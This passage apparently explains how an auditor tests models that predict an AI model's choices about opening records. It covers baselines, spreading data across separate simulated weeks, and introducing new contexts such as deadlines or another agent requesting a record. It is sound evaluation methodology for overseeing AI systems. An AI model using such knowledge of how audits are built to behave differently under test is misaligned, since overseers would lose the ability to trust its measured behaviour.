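The auditor can score each model by the probability it gave to what the assistant did. She should include a baseline that always predicts the assistant's most common action, since a model of the assistant's values is of little use if it doesn't predict better than that. She also needs data from many separate weeks, because an assistant that opens one record on Monday may open others later that week to stay consistent. Ten openings in one week are therefore much weaker evidence than one opening in each of ten weeks.

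The context-dependent model has an advantage if every context in the simulated week also appeared in the questions, so some weeks should introduce new ones, such as a tight deadline or a second AI agent that asks for the record. If the context-dependent model predicts well in familiar contexts but no better than the simple model in new ones, the auditor has a good description of the assistant's past choices but little basis for predicting its behavior in untested situations.
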